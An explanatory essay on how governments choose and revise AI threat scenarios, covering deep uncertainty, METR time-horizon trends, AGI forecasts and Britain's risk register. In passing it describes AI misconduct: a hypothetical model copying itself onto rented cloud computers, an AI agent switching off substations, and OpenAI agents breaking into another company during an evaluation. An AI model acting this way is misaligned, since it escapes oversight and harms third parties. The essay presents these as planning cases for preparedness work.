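# How governments choose threat scenarios for AI policy and revise them when they prove wrong

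## Planning scenarios, threat models and deep uncertainty

A government writing policy on artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide which dangers to address. These might include a terrorist asking a chatbot for help with a virus, or the loss of a large share of office jobs within a year. Officials can consult decades of records on floods and house fires, but the records for most AI dangers are short or missing, so they have to choose which scenarios to work from. That choice shapes the laws they draft and the experts they hire, usually long before anyone knows whether the scenario was right.

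### Forecasts, scenarios and threat models

A forecast is a claim about what is likely, and it can turn out right or wrong. A careful forecaster attaches a probability, such as a 30 per cent chance that within two years an AI system will be able to run a cyberattack from start to finish without human help. Most forecasting models extend past trends. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science's guide for British civil servants, warns that such models rest on a fixed view of how the whole system works, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the world changes.

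A planning scenario is a described future or event that officials assume when they design or test a policy. They don't have to believe it will happen. A fire drill that assumes a fire on the third floor is worth holding even if the third floor never burns. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives policy teams five possible futures without estimating how likely each one is. Other scenarios describe a single event. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. They then ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers would be needed to stop it. Officials can work on those questions without knowing how probable the event is.

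A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by what route, at what point and on what scale. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for developers to do something similar, named "risk modelling". It describes this as "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialize" (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces such pathways for six risks, step by step from the first hazard to the final harm.

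A forecast, a scenario and a threat model can all concern the same subject, such as an AI model that is good at writing malicious software. The forecast might be that anyone will be able to download such a model within eighteen months. The scenario might be that one becomes available next Tuesday. The threat model might be that a criminal gang downloads it, strips out the safeguards, finds a flaw in hospital software and locks the records of forty hospitals. The forecast could prove right and the threat model still be wrong if the attacker is a hostile state that wants to read the records and leaves them unlocked.

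### From a scenario to staff and money

Suppose a ministry plans around a scenario in which a company puts a powerful model on sale and a malicious customer does damage with it a few weeks later. Officials therefore assume that the model can hurt nobody outside the company before its release. On that assumption, they require developers to test each model for dangerous abilities before release and a regulator to check the results. Staffing this measure with forty testers at £120,000 each would cost £4.8 million a year.

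By then the head of the testing team is managing a queue of launches, and nothing in her budget states the scenario's assumption that danger starts at release. If a model breaks into an outside company's network during the developer's own trials, three months before launch, the forty testers will not have started evaluating it. The assumption was load-bearing, meaning that its failure forces a significant change in the plan.

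The real European rules are more careful than this invented plan. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models, developers carry out a full risk assessment at least before they place a model on the EU market. They also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, including before release, so the rules allow for the possibility of harm before launch.

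Their chain also ends with staffing. In a statement accompanying the chapter, the independent experts who led the drafting call for 100 people in the safety unit of the AI Office, the Commission body responsible for these rules, and 200 people to implement the Act as a whole. They also say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the strictest duties. The Act presumes that those duties apply to any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). The drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years. If the Commission doesn't change the threshold, rules written for a handful of companies could cover many more.

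### Risk and deep uncertainty

Planners distinguish risk from uncertainty, following the economist Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921. Risk can be calculated as the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. Uncertainty is deep when people don't agree on the inputs to that calculation. According to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a short guide from the American research institute RAND, they may disagree about how the system works, how probable the various outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters.

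AI policy involves disagreements about how the system works, what is likely to happen and how to weigh the outcomes. Experts dispute whether free access to a model's parameters helps attackers more than defenders. According to Mengesha and colleagues, expert estimates of when very advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. Even people who agree on every fact could disagree about how much medical progress to give up for a smaller chance of catastrophe.

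This matters for the choice of method because a threat's rank by expected cost can depend on which experts a ministry consults. A flood that costs £5 billion and happens once in 50 years on average has an expected cost of £100 million a year. Experts might disagree about the yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack that would cost £50 billion, with one group putting it at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 10,000. The attack's expected cost would be £5 billion a year on the first estimate, which is 50 times the flood's, and £5 million a year on the second, which is one-twentieth of the flood's.

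If most experts agree on how likely each danger is, officials can rank dangers by expected harm and prepare for those that rank highest. National risk registers, the official lists of emergencies that a country might face, work broadly in this way, and critics call the approach "predict-then-act". Without agreed probabilities, the ranking depends on arbitrary inputs. RAND instead recommends examining many plausible futures and looking for a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across them even if it is best in none, and that officials can adjust as they learn more.

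Leaving out probabilities does not remove judgement, because somebody still decides which futures to include. If eight of ten scenarios involve terrorists, a policy that does well in "most scenarios" will be one that works against terrorists. Mengesha and colleagues favour leaving scenarios unweighted, but concede that the choice of scenarios then acts as a weighting. That judgement is harder to see, and so harder to challenge, than a published probability.

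Some questions in an AI plan are not deeply uncertain, because more data can answer them. A survey can establish how many firms use AI tools, and repeated tests can show how often a given model refuses a dangerous request. The Government Office for Science holds that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data, but that is too broad for questions like these. A planner does better to assess each question separately and use the methods for deep uncertainty only for those that more data will not settle soon.

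### The main classes of AI threat

Five classes recur in government planning and in the research around it:

- In biological misuse, someone uses an AI system to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen or toxin.
- In an AI-enabled cyberattack, an attacker uses AI to find weaknesses in computer systems and exploit them faster, more cheaply or in more places than people could alone.
- In a loss of control, AI systems act outside anyone's control, and regaining control is hard or impossible.
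- In a concentration of power, a company, a state or a small group uses its command of advanced AI to gain an economic or political position that others can no longer check.
- In mass job loss, employers replace workers with AI faster than the workers can find other employment.

Mengesha and colleagues treat the first four as the most severe. A cyberattack is an acute risk, a discrete event that needs an emergency response, whereas job loss will often be a chronic risk, which builds up slowly and can be handled through ordinary policy. Job losses spread over fifteen years are a matter for colleges and tax offices, but the same losses within one year would look much more like an emergency.

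No official list is complete, and the lists disagree. A European Commission press release quoted by ASIS International names chemical and biological weapons and loss of control among the risks that developers must address. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* splits loss of control into a sudden and a gradual form, adds environmental and geopolitical risk, and has no separate entry for jobs. The widest survey, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), gathers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications in its latest edition. Harms from interactions between AI systems appear in only 7 per cent of those classifications. This figure reflects how much attention authors have paid to the subject and does not measure how dangerous such interactions are.

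### How a threat model can be mismatched

A threat model can get the class right and still be mismatched. It is mismatched when it differs from the actual threat in actor, route, timing or scale, or when it omits the threat. The examples in the table are invented.

| Mismatch | What officials planned for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Missing threat | Cyberattacks and weapons | Millions of savers followed the same bad advice from a popular AI assistant and started a run on a sound bank |
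| Wrong actor | Saboteurs who use AI to cut off electricity | A power company's own AI agent, under orders to save money, switched off substations |
| Wrong route | Attackers who break into a ministry through flaws in its software | Attackers used cloned voices to talk staff into giving up their passwords |
| Wrong timing | Call-centre jobs that disappear over ten years | Employers cut a third of the jobs in one winter |
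| Wrong scale | One hospital offline for a day | Every hospital with the same software supplier offline for three weeks |

The ministry that waited for release day also got the timing wrong, because timing includes the stage in a model's life as well as the calendar date. Slattery and colleagues draw similar distinctions when they sort risks by whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it comes before or after deployment. They could not assign 21 per cent of the risks they coded to humans or AI alone, either because the harm came from the two interacting or because the source's description was unclear. Such cases will be hard to handle under plans that assign terrorists to the police and malfunctions to an engineering regulator.

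The best-known real mismatch between a planning scenario and events comes from public health. Mengesha and colleagues recount that an influenza pandemic stood at the top of the British risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that arrived was COVID-19. Officials had anticipated the right class of threat, but their preparations had not allowed for transmission by people without symptoms, which was an important part of how the disease spread.

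### Who chooses the scenarios

In most states, several bodies choose threat scenarios, each for its own purpose. Risk-assessment offices decide which emergencies the whole government should prepare for. In Britain, the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, does this.

Foresight units look further ahead and describe possible futures without ranking them. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) describes a team that trains civil servants, scans for early signs of change and supports departments that want their own scenarios. The guide also points readers to the work of Policy Horizons Canada and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures.

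Defence and homeland-security planners use scenarios to work out which forces and equipment they need. Their choices can outlast the worries that produced them. Of the 15 National Planning Scenarios that the US government adopted in the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that this skewed the list of response capabilities that officials derived from them. (A response capability is something a government can do in a crisis, such as detecting or containing a threat.)

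Regulators choose threat scenarios when they specify which dangers a company must test for. Under the European Code, they share that choice with the companies, because each developer identifies the risks of its own model and reports to the AI Office. AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, choose in a more technical way. Their staff adopt a threat model, whether or not anyone calls it that, when they decide which dangerous abilities to test for before a model's release.

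Some work is not assigned to any of these bodies. The experts who led the drafting of the European safety chapter reported that nobody in the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI and considering what they meant for the Office's work. They asked for a foresight unit with a strong technical record. In Britain, Mengesha and colleagues find that nobody has been named to work out, across departments, what the state would need to do in an AI crisis.

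### Two kinds of error

A planner can make two kinds of error: preparing for a threat that never arrives, and failing to prepare for one that does. With a fixed budget, reducing one tends to increase the other. A ministry that adds ten scenarios to its list will miss fewer threats, but it will also buy more equipment that nobody uses and have less to spend on each threat.

Simple arithmetic can narrow the dispute even when nobody trusts the probabilities. If a standing team costs £20 million a year and would cut the damage from a particular event by £4 billion, it pays for itself if the event's yearly chance is above 1 in 200. Officials whose advisers' estimates range from 1 in 20 to 1 in 20,000 still have no answer, but they know the decision depends on whether they believe the chance is above that threshold.

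Mengesha and colleagues think narrow preparations are unlikely to be useful, because even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as described. They prefer response capabilities that help in many different crises, such as knowing in advance which agency takes charge. These capabilities reduce the trade-off but don't remove it, because some measures work against only one threat. For example, good cooperation between agencies doesn't make a vaccine work against the wrong virus.

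The two errors also come to light at different times, because auditors can count an unused stockpile every year but a neglected threat does no visible harm until it arrives. Success is hard to recognise as well. If the release tests prevent an attack, auditors will see only that £4.8 million was spent and no attack took place.

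## What is known about where AI is heading

Planners can safely leave out a scenario only if the evidence makes it implausible, so the range of scenarios they need depends on the evidence about AI progress. Measurements up to November 2026 leave little doubt that AI systems have been improving fast at tasks with checkable answers. They are a much less precise guide to how fast AI will improve over the next few years, and they don't show when employers or attackers will start using the improvements.

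### Task length as a measure of AI capability

The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

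A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works unattended. The model usually finishes the tasks it completes several times faster than a person. Its even chance of success at that length is an average, and results vary widely between tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knows the code would often be much quicker.

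*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. Later that year, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt split the trend by year in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the doubling time since 2024 with a larger set of tasks and found it was 89 days. Press accounts in November 2026, such as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gave a doubling time of four months.

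| Period | Doubling time | Who calculated or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 alone | About 185 days | Greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | Greenblatt |
| 2024 onwards, calculated in January 2026 | 89 days | METR |
| Trend as reported in November 2026 | About 4 months | Newsroom America |

British officials have used figures at the fast end of this range. The Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios cite METR horizons of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months.

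### How far to trust the doubling times

The estimates differ partly because they cover different years and partly because METR changed its tasks. In the January 2026 recalculation, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the earlier series, because some were no longer available and others had never been close to the frontier. The trend also shifts with the mix of tasks.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid doubling in time horizons after March 2024 may reflect models improving within this easier range.

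It cannot be the whole explanation, because the horizon kept rising quickly afterwards. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes in April 2025, so the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 implies a doubling time of a little under four months. This estimate is rough because the two measurements use different versions of the task set.

The level of the horizon is less certain than its growth. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and relied on estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), examines how errors in the human times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling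 time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

### The capability index and the exhausted tests

A second measure supports a doubling time of about four months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score for general capability. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Epoch's estimate that the best models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. Scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

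The technology writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, as a rule of thumb, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. By that rule, a gain of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and a gain of 16.4 points means it doubles every 3.7 months. The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

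Progress in AI has also made many of the tests that researchers built to track it less useful. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to be hard when it appeared in 2020, and GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, close to the 90 per cent of human experts. ARC-AGI-2, a newer puzzle test described in May 2025, was designed to resist memorisation and brute force, but by February 2026 the best system scored about 85 per cent. In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that AI systems often reach the ceiling of leading tests within two years.

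A high test score does not always mean that an AI model is highly capable. In one experiment described in the RAND review, researchers hid an answer option from MMLU questions, and GPT-4 guessed the missing option correctly 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it might have seen the test during training. Developers can also have access to the tests. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced a result.

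### Where measurement has broken down

METR's measure reached its limit in May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to the chart. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A planner could still see that the best models were improving, but the chart no longer showed by how much.

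In November 2026, METR published a new set of evaluations that included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's summary of coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

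The likely reason is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show, as in choosing a new research direction. Progress should therefore be fastest on the tests that are easiest to mark.

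Company records give a view of less tidy work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents finish real research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Even in October, agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, although the best models had reached task lengths of 12 hours on METR's benchmark eight months earlier. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of cases when monitoring a training run, but in 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

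Naam concludes from such records that the famous charts are badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into task lengths are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts would predict.

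His case is strong on how capable AI is but weaker on how fast it is improving. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones. But agents at OpenAI did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. The length of task they could complete about 23 per cent of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that part of that gain may come from staff choosing different tasks to hand over. A model can also improve quickly at tasks it sometimes completes while its reliability improves slowly, and for many uses reliability matters more.

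### What happens if the trend continues

How soon the horizon reaches a working month of 167 hours depends on the doubling time. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon has to grow 14-fold, which takes 3.8 doublings.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks arrive | Horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | May 2028 | About 3,700 hours (nearly 2 working years) |
| 4 months | May 2027 | About 280,000 hours (about 140 working years) |
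| 89 days | January 2027 | More than 10 million hours (over 5,000 working years) |

Doubling times of seven months and four months give dates only a year apart for the first milestone, month-long tasks, but the task lengths they project for the end of 2030 differ by a factor of about 70. If a regulator began an 18-month recruitment and training programme in November 2026, the new staff would be ready in May 2028. Month-long tasks would become possible that same month at the slower rate and a year earlier at the faster one.

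Each of these rows assumes that a past rate will hold, without accounting for the money, chips and ideas that produced it, so none is a forecast. METR uses an exponential curve because it fits the data better than the alternatives and because no slowdown has appeared. METR also notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can imply very different ceilings. The absence of a slowdown so far is therefore little evidence of when one might begin.

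The starting point is uncertain as well. If the true horizon in February 2026 was higher or lower by a factor of 2.3, the date for month-long tasks would move by about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower. Even then, the model would fail half the time, and the tasks would be well specified. The figures for 2030 have no practical meaning at the faster rates, because nobody can time a person on a task that takes 140 years.

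### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A constant doubling time would be the wrong assumption if AI systems were speeding up AI research. METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using the company's data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test results was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that METR thought the figure for AI capability on well-defined tasks more generally could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

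METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. It gives little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. It also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

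Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR is sure that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, so the field as a whole may be advancing more slowly than Anthropic.

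METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and said it was not confident in that conclusion. Planners therefore have good reason to include a scenario in which progress accelerates, though they can't infer from this finding how long the acceleration would last.

### Surveys, markets and models

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the review by Sarma and colleagues defines as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The review compares three main ways of estimating when AGI might arrive. Language models drafted most of its text under human direction, and the four human authors checked the facts and corrected the drafts, which sometimes cited papers that did not exist.

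| Method | Earlier central estimate | Later central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 2060 (asked in 2022) | 2047 (asked in 2023) |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
| Model based on computing power | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2030 (with updated trends) |

The rows cover different events. The survey was about machines that outperform people at every task. Metaculus has to settle its questions by concrete tests, which set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, so its dates tend to be earlier. The third method estimates when companies will have as much computing power as some reference point, usually the human brain, and estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude.

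Forecasts can vary with the wording of the question, even within one survey. Researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that can outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the researchers answered it in 2023, when METR's time horizons were still only minutes long. Officials who cite it as current opinion are therefore relying on views that predate most of the progress in the trend data.

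Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus have a good record on short-term questions with clear answers, but that does not show they can predict when an unprecedented event will happen. In markets where people bet money, questions that take decades to settle tie up their bets, and a rich trader can move the price when few others are trading. Nobody has systematically replicated the main computing-power models.

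The Forecasting Research Institute runs an expert panel that also forecasts nearer events. Its median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Members disagreed sharply about specific achievements. They were asked how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at about 81 per cent and another quarter at only 30 per cent.

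All of these methods have produced earlier dates over time. Sarma and colleagues treat this shared direction as a strong signal, but the specific dates as weak evidence. I would not give the agreement more weight than they do, because their review notes that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they could make the same mistakes.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

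Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it has not arrived. An older study of 95 predictions, cited in the RAND review, found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past forecasts that had failed. Forecasts of intermediate steps are more useful, though some have overestimated progress and others have underestimated it.

Some people expected faster progress than occurred. In 2025 Greenblatt took seriously the possibility that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI systems automating AI research within about two years. By the end of that year, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Naam calculates that *AI 2027* overestimates by a factor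 of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that AI can handle in late 2026.

Others underestimated AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who built the best-known computing-power model, revised her predictions about software agents after only a month because they had progressed faster than she expected, according to *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Greenblatt, who had considered overly fast progress plausible in 2025, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

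Mowshowitz reads the Anthropic findings as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule, while Naam considers the same scenario far too fast. Mowshowitz compares the scenario with the pace of research at one company, and Naam compares it with the length of task that an agent can complete reliably. A scenario can be too slow on one measure and too fast on another, so a single verdict on whether it "came true" is of little use to a planner.

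The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts, shows how quickly even a careful summary can become outdated. Its first edition came out in January 2025. AI capabilities then advanced too quickly for annual reports to keep up, so the writers had to publish updates that October and November, before the second edition in February 2026.

The METR findings have since prompted warnings with much shorter timelines. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, quoted in the Swedish news service Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. He gave no probability in that remark, so it cannot be scored like a forecast, but a ministry planning only for the 2030s would miss the scenario he described.

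### Three disputes behind the dates

Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to three questions. Better definitions would not settle these questions, because people with similar training still answer them differently when they look at the same data.

Researchers disagree about whether present methods, with more computing power and data, are enough to reach AGI. Those who think they are point out that performance has improved predictably with scale over several orders of magnitude. Critics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan as people do. The supply of high-quality human text is also limited, and by one estimate developers will use up the public stock between 2026 and 2032. Good results on unfamiliar problems with many steps would be evidence that present methods are enough, but better scores on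 familiar tests would be consistent with either view.

The diffusion dispute is about how quickly a capable AI system would change the economy. One side expects rapid adoption because competition would force firms to use such systems, and very capable systems would help firms install them. The other side expects regulation, legal liability, public opposition and the slow work of reorganising a business to delay adoption. Early adoption data cannot be used to settle the dispute, because a technology that will transform the economy in twenty years and one that will change little may both have almost no effect on economic statistics at first.

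The third dispute concerns takeoff, meaning the speed of improvement once AI systems reach human level at important mental tasks. If AI can do most AI research work, years of progress might fit into months, possibly inside a company and out of public view. People who expect a gradual takeoff argue that partly capable systems would transform the world first, which would give warning. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to hold progress back for a decade or more. The Anthropic findings make the first stage of a speed-up more credible, but they come from a period when people still directed the research. In November 2026, according to iXBT, OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models.

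These questions are still open, so a set of scenarios that leaves out either a slowdown or a sharp acceleration assumes an answer that nobody has. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes a slowdown among its four scenarios for 2030, and the British scenarios range from slower progress to a takeoff. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments plan for a short timeline as they do for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely it is. After the METR findings, one of those colleagues, Rachel Steratore, again argued for preparing now, in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

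### AI capability, adoption and harm

A trend in AI capability is not enough to predict how fast people will adopt AI or how much harm will follow. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American manufacturing did not show large productivity gains until two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and the Government Office for Science reports that ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. Those figures include people who use ChatGPT for very little of their work.

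Evidence on the deeper effects is mixed. Research in Denmark found that AI had minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. In a randomised trial by METR with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI, although they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Neither study covers the models of late 2026, but the trial is a reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own gains.

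Cost could slow adoption too. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. An AI company may find that worthwhile, but most employers would compare it with the salary of the person whose work the agents would do. Prices may fall, so planners have reason to consider both fast and slow adoption.

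AI can cause harm before it is widely adopted. A cyberattack requires only one capable attacker, whereas a mass loss of jobs requires many employers to change how they work. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during an evaluation, with no customer involved. Harm can also grow more slowly than AI capability if defenders use the same systems to repair software faster than attackers can exploit it, or if safeguards keep people from obtaining dangerous knowledge. In two of the British scenarios, AI progress slows to a similar degree, but security measures contain most harms in one and are less effective in the other.

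How long a government can wait depends on the threat. Labour ministry officials can watch wages and job vacancies and adjust their plans as the effects of AI appear, although a very fast change would leave them little time. Security officials may have to act before AI is widely used, because an attacker may not need it to be.

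## How national risk registers choose and rank scenarios

Britain's national risk register is among the best documented of the official lists that rank emergencies. The Cabinet Office compiles the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version without the most sensitive material as the National Risk Register. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July 2026. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register covers 95 risks, including floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. It has no separate entry for AI.

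### How a risk gets onto the list

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published an internal Cabinet Office guide to the process, which starts when a department or agency proposes a new risk. The department writes a case and cites evidence such as an emergency abroad, new research or a change in what an attacker can do.

The risk then has to pass four tests. It must meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or seriously threaten national security. It must have a credible chance of happening within the assessment period. It must do enough damage to seriously challenge responders. Finally, its consequences should differ from those of risks already on the list, because the assessment is a representative selection in which one national blackout can represent many blackouts with different causes.

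A steering group from across government asks whether the proposed scenario has consequences that no other entry covers and whether it is much more likely than entries with similar consequences. The group also considers where the scenario would probably rank and how that would affect emergency planning. If the risk falls short, perhaps because its description is too specific to assess or there is too little evidence, the group sets it aside for future review.

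Those two reasons can keep an unfamiliar danger off a register. Suppose a science ministry had proposed in 2019 that an AI agent might break into a series of companies without anyone ordering it to. Officials would have had no past cases from which to assess a general version of the scenario. A detailed version that named a type of model and a route of attack would have been easier to picture, but it might have been too specific to score.

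### Writing the reasonable worst case

Floods range from minor to catastrophic, so officials have to decide which version to score. The department responsible for the risk writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, the most severe version that is still plausible. Under the guide, the department should base it on material such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. Without this common standard, officials might compare the mildest version of one risk with the most severe version of another.

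In the 2026 edition, the river flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. Panels of outside experts and government specialists review the scenarios.

The requirement for evidence keeps departments from inventing disasters to attract funding, but it also favours dangers that have happened before. A single scenario also leaves out differences that matter to responders, because two diseases could kill the same number of people but require different equipment, laws and advice.

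### Scoring likelihood and impact

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) defines likelihood as the chance that the worst-case scenario happens at least once in the assessment period, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards. The last column converts the five-year figures into approximate yearly chances.

| Score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, if the period is five years |
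|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% | More than 1 in 18 |
| 4 | 5 to 25% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | Less than 1 in 2,500 |

The top band starts as low as 25 per cent because everything in the assessment is fairly unlikely. The bottom band is so wide that a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 3,000 gets the same score as one with a chance of 1 in 90,000.

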